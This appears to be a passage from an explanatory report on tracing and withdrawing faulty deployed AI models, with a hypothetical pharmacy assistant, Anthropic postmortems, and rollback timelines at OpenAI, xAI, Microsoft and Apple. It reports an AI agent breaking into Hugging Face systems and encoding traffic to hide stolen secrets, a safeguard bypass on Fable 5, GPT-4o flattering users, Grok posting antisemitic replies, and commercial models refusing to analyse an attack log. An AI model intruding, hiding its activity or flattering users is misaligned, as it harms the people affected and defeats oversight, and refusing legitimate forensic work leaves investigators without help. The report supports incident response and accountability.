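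Finally, a rollback changes only what the system does next. If an agent has sent emails or placed orders, the operator has to correct each one separately. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before allowing a new version to take them. The pharmacy would have to contact every customer who had received the wrong advice. If neither version were safe, it could withdraw the assistant and send questions to its pharmacists, provided it had kept enough of them available.

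## Can the records show what happened?

Rolling back to the January version of the assistant would protect other customers, but the investigator would still have to explain the answer given on 14 March. The explanation requires five facts, and no single record contains all of them.

| What the investigator has to establish | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Which version answered the customer | A deployment record, or a signature on the answer itself |
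| Which settings applied | A deployment record that covers the serving stack |
| What text the model received | The saved conversation, with any documents the assistant looked up |
| What that version had learned from | An inventory or an attested training record |
| Whether anyone had altered the files | A signed manifest, and the files themselves |

The first three facts concern how the operator ran the model on a particular day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice published a detailed account of faults in how it ran its models, and both times its engineers took weeks to find them.

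### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three separate faults in the serving stack.

| Fault | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations | 5 August | Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached its own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September |
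| Misconfigured servers sometimes produced stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September |
| New sampling code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | Anthropic rolled back the code on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The router also tended to send a user back to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

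An investigator who knows only when someone received a Sonnet 4 answer can't tell whether the wrong server produced it. For an answer from that worst hour, the chance was about one in six. A log of which server handled each request would have shown which one produced the answer.

The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the model sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a second bug that the workaround had hidden. The second bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that a server processes together). It also came and went depending on what the server had just computed and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the code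 there as a precaution.

Anthropic tried changes on small canary groups first and ran benchmarks, but the benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff had no clear way to connect them to a particular change and didn't suspect the traffic adjustment. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about.

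### Three changes around an unchanged API in 2026

The second case involved Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.
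- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The code should have done this once per session, but it kept doing so at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its replies short. Programming quality fell, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

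Tests had again missed all three. Many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the reasoning bug in most sessions. The prompt line about length had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the damage it caused only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

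Some users had evidence beyond their impressions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but InfoQ considered the symptoms she described a close match for the three causes Anthropic identified.

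Another user reported that the instruction to be brief was still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. Outsiders had no dated list of system prompts to check this against. Users also complained that Claude Code used Haiku, a cheaper model, for more work than they expected, and that they could see this only in the most detailed logs. For those tasks, the model name on the screen did not reliably identify the model that had done the work.

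### What a deployment record has to cover

Anthropic mentions no change to any model's weights in either account, so a digest or signature of the weights would have matched throughout. The only exception would be the servers for longer conversations, if Anthropic had loaded them with a separately trained version, but the postmortem treats the difference as one of configuration.

A record that could have helped needs more in it:

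| What to record for each answer | Which of the six faults it would have helped to find |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Probably none |
| Server that answered, and its configuration | Misrouted requests, stray characters |
| Versions of the engine, compiler and sampling code, and the batch size | Vanishing words |
| Settings that came with the request | Lower effort |
| Digest of the exact text the model received | Lost reasoning |
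| Versions of the system prompt and safety filters | The limit on length |

An operator can keep this record in two parts. A change log lists what the operator altered, when, and on which servers. A request log has a short entry for each answer, with the time, the server and a configuration number in place of the full configuration. If each entry takes up 200 bytes and the pharmacy's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, a year of entries takes up about 730 MB, less than a tenth of the size of the assistant's compressed weights.

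The server that does the work should write the entry. Anthropic's engineers intended the router to send short conversations to ordinary servers and Claude Code to clear old reasoning once. A record copied from those plans would have shown both systems working correctly. For the same reason, the digest should cover the text that reached the model, after any trimming by Claude Code or a similar program.

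Staff couldn't have identified the compiler bug from these entries alone, because every server was running the version its engineers had chosen. But they could have used the entries to sort complaints by version and notice that one had far more than the others. Sharif's proposed chain of signed answers would have been less useful, since it has no field for sampling settings or filters.

### How long to keep the logs

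Three weeks passed between the advice and the pharmacy's investigation. If the pharmacy deleted its logs after fourteen days, the entry for 14 March would have been gone a week before the investigation. Some harms take much longer to discover, which is an argument for keeping logs for years. Some laws set a minimum period.

But customers tell this assistant about their illnesses. The theft of years of such conversations would be serious, and staff could also misuse them. Anthropic's limits on what engineers may read are reasonable for the same reason. It has kept those limits and plans better tools for investigating the problems users report.

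The pharmacy could keep its request log for years, because without the conversations the log contains little about anyone's health. It could delete the text of the conversations after a few months and keep a digest of each one, computed with a secret value so that nobody can guess the contents. If a customer later produced her own saved copy, the pharmacy could compute its digest and confirm that the copy was genuine, as long as it matched the original exactly.

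A log that the pharmacy's own administrator can edit is weak evidence in court. Sending a digest of each day's log to an outside party would expose later changes, though not an entry that was false from the start.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

After a break-in, the records have to show whether anyone altered the files. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI agent had got into part of the company's systems. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. Staff used AI models to work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused because the log was full of attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

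A fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary, in which the company counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company could compare its own platform's logs with the agent's, which staff recovered from an outside machine while stopping the intrusion. Few investigators will have the intruder's own logs, and even here the total includes only the actions that staff could recover.

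The agent had encoded much of its traffic, so having the logs wasn't enough. The IT company noze reports in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that analysts found after decoding the traffic.

Hugging Face's findings differ in strength. It positively verified its published software packages and container images by matching them to their expected digests. Its finding on public models is weaker. According to the July disclosure, staff found no evidence of tampering, but that result depends on how much the logs captured and how well staff searched them. The agent gained permission to change some of the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary from August, calls such results "bounded findings": no altered package reached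 users, but the agent could have altered one.

The same commentary approves of how Hugging Face dated its corrections. The company first gave a misleading figure for the length of the intrusion, then clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems. An investigator needs to know which period applies when deciding which logs to examine. In July, noze pointed out that all of this was still the victim's own account and that no independent forensic team had confirmed it.

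### What signatures would have added for outsiders

After the intrusion, the pharmacy could have checked its base model against a manifest saved at the first download, without relying on Hugging Face. Someone downloading the model for the first time in August would have needed the developer's signature or a digest published somewhere Hugging Face didn't control.

Where the developer signs also matters. Many software registries now accept uploads directly from an automated build process, without a password. Nesbitt warns that the process then serves as the credential, so anyone who takes it over can publish a malicious release. An agent with permission to change source code might be able to take over the process and publish a release with valid signatures. But the agent couldn't produce the developer's own signature if the developer signed the model elsewhere with a separate key.

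This evidence helps only if the downloading software checks it. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) used a simulated compromised repository to test 25 package managers, the programs that download and install software components. Only two checked every package, and nine more did so if the project had a saved list of digests. Only one verified signatures by default. The study tested ordinary software, but automatic checks on models are rare too.

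Even with signatures, only the logs could have shown that the agent read five datasets belonging to customers, because reading a file doesn't change its digest.

### Why repeating the question may not repeat the answer

If the pharmacy has kept everything, the investigator can load the February assistant with the same prompt and settings and ask the customer's question again, but the assistant may still give a different answer.

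Sampling is one reason the same prompt can produce different text. A chat model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one partly by chance. The computer generates the random numbers for these picks from a starting number called a seed, so an operator who saves the seed can reproduce the same random numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this removes only the randomness in sampling, not differences in the calculation itself. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the text can differ even with the same prompt, settings and seed.

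Those differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100, get 100.4 and round it to 100. Adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

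For years, engineers mostly blamed this variation on the unpredictable timing of graphics processors. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that the main cause was usually changing batch sizes. Servers process requests in batches, and the software splits its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer a customer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then be different.

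Engineers have found several ways to prevent this:

- **The same order for every batch.** The software can add numbers in one fixed order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular inference engines, have adopted this method. It needs specially written code for each operation and type of hardware, and it constrains every request, including those that don't need it.
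- **Checking afterwards.** LLM-42 itself generates text in the normal way, recalculates it in a fixed order and goes back to the first point where the two disagree. The extra work grows with the share of requests that need a repeatable answer.
- **Batches of a fixed shape.** *CoRun* fills up batches with padding. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each deployment and protects only the requests that need it, using a standard engine.

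*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact repetition is now a solvable engineering problem, though solving it involves trade-offs. With a method such as *BlockLock*'s, the deployment record has to include the fixed batch size, because a replay with another size could produce a different result. The pharmacy would also have had to switch on one of these methods before 14 March.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that variation between answers is a valuable part of how models work, and that forcing them to be deterministic does harm. This objection applies more to ordinary use than to an investigation, where an operator can make the model deterministic for the replay alone. But it does suggest that generating many answers would be a better experiment than a single replay, because one answer reveals little about a system that can give many.

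The investigator could ask each version the question 1,000 times. If the February assistant recommended the combination in 40 answers and the January one never did, the fault very likely came in with the February release, even if no answer matched the customer's word for word. Zero in 1,000 would mean that the January assistant's true rate is probably below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 30 bad answers to 10,000 such questions.

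The investigator can also feed the reply the customer received to each version and calculate the probability it assigns to each word, without generating any new text. If the February assistant gives the whole reply a thousand times the probability that the January one does, that is strong evidence that the February version produced it. Two versions trained on nearly the same data might be too similar to tell apart this way.

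### Testing a hosted model from outside

If the pharmacy rented its model from a hosting company instead, it couldn't inspect the files. The company might advertise one model and secretly send some requests to a cheaper one. A test for this substitution has two important measures. The false-alarm rate is how often the test flags an honest company, and its power is how often it catches a dishonest one.

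Honest providers make such tests difficult. They choose different sampling settings, add their own system prompts and compress models to different degrees, usually without documenting it, and all of this changes the text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to tolerate these differences. The tester needs a local copy of the advertised model and proceeds in four steps:

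1. Send the provider 200 prompts and save the replies.
2. Use the local copy to calculate how surprising each reply is, compared with what the model would typically write. The score is in standard deviations, so most genuine replies fall between −2 and 2.
3. Adjust for the provider's settings by finding the temperature (the setting that controls how adventurous the sampling is) at which the scores average zero.
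4. Count the replies that still score above 3, and raise the alarm if there are more than an honest provider would be likely to produce.

The third step works because an honest provider's settings shift all the replies together, while a substitute model adds a few replies that stay odd at any temperature. In one set of tests, the limit was 7 odd replies out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was 6.9% at the worst endpoint and far lower at most of the others. They then simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to another model:

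| Advertised model and substitute | Length of replies | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a smaller Gemma 4 | Short | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous Qwen release | Short | 33% | 62% |
| The same pair | Long | 69% | 93% |
| The same pair, with the old release running on its developer's own platform | Long | 0% | 0% |

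The last row matters to an investigator because a provider that forgot to upgrade some of its servers would also be serving the previous release, and the test may miss this kind of accidental mix-up.

Faults that affect a small share of requests are also hard to catch. The fault at Anthropic that misrouted 0.8% of requests would have affected one or two replies in a sample of 200. At 16%, it would have affected about 32, but those replies still came from a Claude model and might not have looked odd enough to count.

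An alarm isn't proof of cheating either. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers cheat, and a test catches all of them but also flags 6.9% of the honest ones. That is about 66 false alarms, so most of the flagged providers would be honest. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the highest Mei and colleagues found for long Qwen replies, the test would flag only about two honest providers. They also tested a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged it in 79% of trials with short replies and 99% with long ones, but endpoints that had compressed the model to 4 bits nearly always passed when replies were short.

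Earlier tests did worse in the same comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the provider's replies among 100 from a local copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. Its experiments covered compressed, fine-tuned and replaced models. Mei and colleagues adapted this test and set its detection threshold to tolerate legitimate differences. Their version never caught a 10% substitution with 200 requests, though the test's inventors might have got better results.

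The investigator could not have learned much about 14 March from any of these methods. They assess a provider's service on the day of the test, and they assess replies in batches, not individually. The tester also needs the advertised model's weights, so the methods can't be used on Claude or other models whose developers don't release the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of detecting substitution and identifies protected hardware as a possible route to proof, but that needs the provider's cooperation.

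### How far signing, inventories and proof each get

People who put signing first are right that it helps detect tampering. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer's signature would have let a new user check a model without trusting anyone at Hugging Face. A signature wouldn't have helped with either of Anthropic's incidents, because nobody had altered a model file. The developers of Kubernetes, software for running large numbers of containers, describe a similar limit in *One Signed Answer* (2026). The signature on one of their container images shows that the image went through the official release process, but not which source code it came from.

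The investigator must first identify which version of the model gave the answer. An inventory can then lead them to that version's training data and to the pharmacy's other affected models. Inventories could help more with incidents like Anthropic's if operators wrote a new one each time they changed the prompt, filters or engine, but the G7 list has no dedicated element for the system prompt.

Supporters of proof from the start have the best answer to the investigator's first question, because a signed reply ties one answer to one model. Their records also remain reliable when the pharmacy has a motive to lie. However, existing designs concentrate on weights and training data, while all six of Anthropic's faults were elsewhere. Checking the evidence also takes effort, and few people verify how a container image was built. The Kubernetes developers explain that users have to know who builds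 the image, which identity signs the record and which repository the code comes from.

The most useful record for the pharmacy, and one of the simplest, is the version and configuration number written beside each answer. If the server had kept this record, the investigator could have looked up the entry for 14 March in a few minutes. A signature would matter only if someone had reason to doubt the entry.

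## How fast can a deployed model be withdrawn?

Once the pharmacy knows which version gave the wrong advice, it has to stop that version from answering anyone else. The time this takes has four parts:

1. Detect: the time from the faulty version's release until the operator recognises the fault.
2. Decide: the time until the operator starts to act.
3. Execute: the time until the last user stops receiving the faulty version.
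4. Confirm: the time until the operator has checked that no server still runs it.

Confirming a withdrawal prevents further harm only if the withdrawal was incomplete. If one server still has the old version, as at Knight Capital, the harm continues until someone checks.

Companies seldom publish all four times, and mostly publish any of them only after a failure that many users noticed. Quick, quiet rollbacks are therefore missing from the public record, so the cases below probably look worse than ordinary practice.

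### OpenAI's reversal of GPT-4o

OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its GPT-4o update of April 2025, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives an unusually full timeline. OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it sometimes encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. Staff watched early use over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began the full rollback.

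OpenAI says it needed that long to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that on Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were back on the earlier version but paying subscribers were still waiting. For part of that day, the version someone got depended on whether they paid, so an investigator would need to know the account type as well as the time.

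The rollback ended about four days after the release finished, and only about one of those days was spent on the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so finishing even half a day sooner would have been worthwhile. But a test that caught the fault before release would have avoided the four days entirely.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the new version felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and none of its release tests measured flattery. OpenAI believes training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery, so a trial that relied partly on the same ratings was unlikely to expose it.

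OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when the measurements look good. In September 2026 it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), so no users had to be moved off it.

### One evening in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released for general use with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 was released with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. That Friday, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

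Outsiders can reconstruct much of that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order. The monitoring service IsDown (2026) logged Anthropic's status notices, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) has a copy of the notice from AWS, which sells access to Anthropic's models. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's statement, the developer Willison (2026) published the output of a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute.

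| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:01pm | Willison still has access | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 9:26pm | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 9:57pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time | 4 hours 36 minutes |
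| 9:59pm | Willison's script gets an error | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| 10:03pm | Anthropic reports elevated errors on another model, Opus 4.8 | 4 hours 42 minutes |

The time of 4 hours 38 minutes is for one account using Anthropic's API. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, and none of these records shows when the last one did.

Three-quarters of that time passed before Anthropic announced anything. Its staff had to read the order, work out whom it covered and choose how to comply, although they may also have started the technical work. Willison got his first error 69 minutes after the announcement, so the shutdown itself probably took less time than the total.

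Willison still had access for more than an hour after the notice titled "We've suspended access" appeared. An investigator who assumed the service ended when the notice appeared would wrongly rule out Fable 5 as the source of an answer generated at 9:30pm.

### A disagreement about whether to withdraw

The government reached its decision about three days after the models' release. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with senior officials. According to a presidential adviser cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the White House had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic's chief executive had declined.

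Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It later found in testing that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. It also argued that if governments withdrew models over every narrow weakness of this kind, developers could hardly release anything, because no known safeguard is perfect.

Agreeing in advance on what justifies a withdrawal might have shortened this dispute, which better engineering wouldn't have settled. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each way around a safeguard by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Anthropic says it will start countermeasures immediately after confirming a case in the most severe class.

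A shared scale would help most with clear emergencies. In June, however, the two sides disagreed about how much Amazon's method added to existing tools, and people would still have to judge that before scoring it.

### What happened to customers and resellers

Many customers used Fable 5 through other companies' products. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, on the same day. GitLab, a competing platform, still offered the model after it had stopped working. Everyone who chose it got an error until engineers removed it with a fix, and users then had to pick another model, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). At 4:25am Eastern time, nearly six and a half hours after Willison's test failed, the web hosting company Netlify posted a notice about failing requests, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

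These delays prolonged the errors but probably not the use of Fable 5, because the developer can stop all the requests that a reseller passes on to it. If a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, however, the developer has to rely on that company to act, so the time of AWS's notice matters. The notice shows that AWS had received the request by 9:26pm, but not when AWS finished acting on it.

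Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), another copy of the status notice, lists the suspension as a "minor" incident, so customers whose alerts skipped minor incidents may have first learned of it when their requests failed.

Willison's error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's system didn't switch him to it automatically. This is inconvenient for a customer whose application stops working overnight, but for a pharmacy it is much safer, because after an automatic switch a model that its staff have never tested could start answering questions about medicines without their knowledge. A customer can avoid both problems by testing a second model beforehand and setting its software to switch when the first one is withdrawn.

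The substitute model also needs enough capacity for the extra traffic. Anthropic reported the errors on Opus 4.8 four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5, which would fit a surge of users switching from Fable 5. The timing could equally be a coincidence, since IsDown logged similar errors on Opus 4.8 earlier that week.

The withdrawal also harmed some users. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight while using the models for vital research. Any judgement about speed has to include this harm. A fast withdrawal protects people from a dangerous model, but it gives customers who depend on the model no time to prepare.

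### The return in July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait longer. Anthropic promised only to re-enable those services as quickly as possible.

Some users of Mythos 5 got it back sooner. The government approved a first group on 26 June, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. A model is easier to restore selectively when its users are a short list of known organisations. Anthropic couldn't have done the same for the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5 without knowing much more about them.

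Fable 5 returned under the same name but with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June needed to test it again in July, because a different model might now answer the same programming question. A deployment record would therefore have to show which model answered.

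### Cases from other companies

xAI was faster to withdraw Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. At about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code around the model and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Staff noticed the next morning and started investigating, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), but they did not disable the chatbot until about 3pm, 16 hours after the update went live.

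Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff had seen the problem. During that time, xAI experimented to find out which of the old instructions were to blame. Under Google's practice of rolling back first, engineers would have restored the previous evening's code before running the experiments. The late hour of the release probably slowed detection too. An operator can shorten detection simply by releasing changes in the morning, when more staff are around to notice problems.

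Microsoft's rollback of Bing Image Creator was much slower. On 18 December 2024 the company announced a new version of the image model DALL-E 3, called PR16, and users soon complained that its pictures looked worse. Microsoft decided to restore the previous version, PR13. Goodwin's *Microsoft reverts Bing Image Creator update amid complaints* quotes a post by Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, who called the process "very slow" and said it had started over a week earlier and would take another two or three weeks. At the time of the post, PR13 was back in use for all "Pro" users and for about 25% of requests using "boosts", which are credits for faster images. Windows Latest (2025) reported the same figures on 8 January.

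At that rate, Microsoft was moving only about 4% of the traffic a day on average. Ribas's post doesn't explain the pace, but having the old model wasn't enough to bring it back quickly.

Apple had to change software on its customers' phones to withdraw its AI summaries of news notifications. It launched the summaries in October 2024, and complaints began in December. One summary falsely attributed to the BBC a headline saying that a murder suspect had shot himself. Willison (2024) wrote on 14 December that he understood the summaries came from a small model on the phone itself. In early January Apple promised changes in the "coming weeks", according to Tom's Guide's *Apple temporarily limits notification summaries in iOS 18.3 update*. It then switched off the news summaries in a test version of iOS 18.3, which MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025)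 covered on 16 January. That was 33 days after Willison's post, and people who weren't testers still had to wait for the finished update and install it.

Three more reports give partial timings:

- Two bugs made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for about 48 hours in May 2026. OpenAI acknowledged them on 15 May and said the next day that it had fixed them, according to Editor J (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.
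- On 17 July 2026 a settings error stopped people from selecting Fable 5. Pingoru's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) records the first notice at 18:32 UTC, a fix at 18:48 and confirmation at 19:43.
- In July 2026 Google removed an AI feature from Google Earth after a day, and Meta removed a photo tool from Instagram after a week, as Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports.

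| Case | Detect | Decide | Execute | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 2 days after full release | Hours for the prompt change, up to a day for the rollback | About 24 hours | Unknown |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 3 days, including the decision | Included under "Detect" | 4 hours 38 minutes for one account | Unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Roughly 7 to 13 hours | Roughly 3 to 9 hours, including execution | Included under "Decide" | Unknown |
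| Bing Image Creator, December 2024 | Up to 2 weeks, including the decision | Included under "Detect" | At least 3 to 4 weeks, by Microsoft's estimate | Unknown |
| Apple's news summaries, 2024–25 | At least 6 weeks | About 3 weeks to promise changes | A week or two to reach testers, longer for everyone else | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026 | Up to 48 hours, including the decision | Included under "Detect" | About a day | Unknown |
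| Fable 5 settings error, July 2026 | Unknown | 16 minutes, including execution | Included under "Decide" | 55 minutes |
| Google Earth feature, July 2026 | About a day for the first three steps | Included under "Detect" | Included under "Detect" | Unknown |
| Instagram photo tool, July 2026 | About a week for the first three steps | Included under "Detect" | Included under "Detect" | Unknown |

The ranges for Grok are wide because xAI said only that it noticed the problem in the morning.

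Noticing the fault and deciding what to do often took longer than making the change, as with Anthropic's faults of August 2025, some of which took weeks to trace. Bing Image Creator is the clearest exception. Faults that stop a service from working are much easier to notice than bad answers, which helps explain why Anthropic dealt with its settings error in just over an hour.

That is the only case with a published time for confirming the fix, and confirming it took more than three times as long as making it. The other companies may well have checked their work without publishing when they finished. Outsiders have some reason to want that information, because a Claude Code user reported in April 2026 that a harmful line was still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal.

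### Reasonable time limits

An operator can't promise to detect every fault within a fixed time, because some faults cause no complaints for weeks. But it can set time limits for what happens afterwards, each starting when it decides to act. The limits below are inferences from the few cases above and the engineering tests described earlier, not an industry standard.

| Action | Suggested limit | Basis |
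|---|---|---|
| Change a prompt or filter | 1 hour | Anthropic fixed its settings error 16 minutes after the first notice |
| Point an alias at an earlier version that is already running | 1 hour | The switch takes seconds, which leaves time for a few test questions; no company in these cases published a timing |
| Switch off a hosted model without replacing it | 5 hours | One customer lost Fable 5 after 4 hours 38 minutes |
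| Replace the model on every server | 24 hours | OpenAI needed about 24 hours for GPT-4o |
| Stop a model on other companies' clouds | 24 hours | AWS had Anthropic's request within about 4 hours, but its finishing time is unknown |
| Remove a model or feature from customers' devices | 2 weeks to offer the update | Apple reached testers within a week or two of promising changes |

The one-hour limit for prompts and filters is the easiest to justify, because the operator only has to change some text or a setting. OpenAI made its prompt change on the same day it recognised the fault. An hour is still long enough to test the change on a few dozen questions first, which matters because a hurried filter can block the wrong things.

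The five-hour limit is generous. Anthropic spent most of its time dealing with an unexpected order from outside the company, and an operator that had rehearsed a shutdown should be able to finish within an hour. But until another company publishes how long its shutdown took, a stricter limit would be a guess.

Microsoft would have missed the 24-hour limit for servers by weeks. The limit is still reasonable, since OpenAI met it on a service with 500 million weekly users. A much shorter limit could lead to a rushed replacement that brings down the whole service. The pharmacy has only a few servers and could aim for an hour or two.

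Withdrawal speed is least certain on clouds run by other companies. A routine fix at Anthropic in September 2025 took up to 12 days to reach all the platforms involved, including Google Cloud. An emergency withdrawal should be faster, but a developer can't count on that unless its contract with the cloud company includes a deadline and a contact who answers at night.

When a model runs on phones or other devices, a company can offer an update within two weeks, but it can't make people install it. It could instead build in a remote switch that turns off the feature that uses the model the next time the device goes online. Most phones could then stop using the old model within a day, although ones that stay offline would continue to use it.

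These actions work best together. The pharmacy could block the dangerous questions with a filter while it finishes the rollback. If it couldn't finish within the time limit, it could switch off the assistant, as xAI did with Grok, until the January version was ready.

It could also set a time limit for the decision itself. The person on duty might have one hour after a credible report of dangerous advice to choose between a block, a rollback and a shutdown, and could act without waiting for a manager. This would cause some unnecessary rollbacks, but for a pharmacy, using an older assistant for an afternoon is much less harmful than putting a patient in hospital. The balance could be different for a model that hospitals depend on.

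### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of these limits apply only when someone still controls the machines. When people download an open-weight model, they get a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can't switch it off, change its filters or find out who has it.

Google's treatment of its open-weight model Gemma in 2025 shows how narrow a withdrawal can be. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had made up news stories about her. On 31 October, according to VentureBeat, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model. But programmers could still use Gemma through Google's API and anyone could download the weights, according to the news report *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

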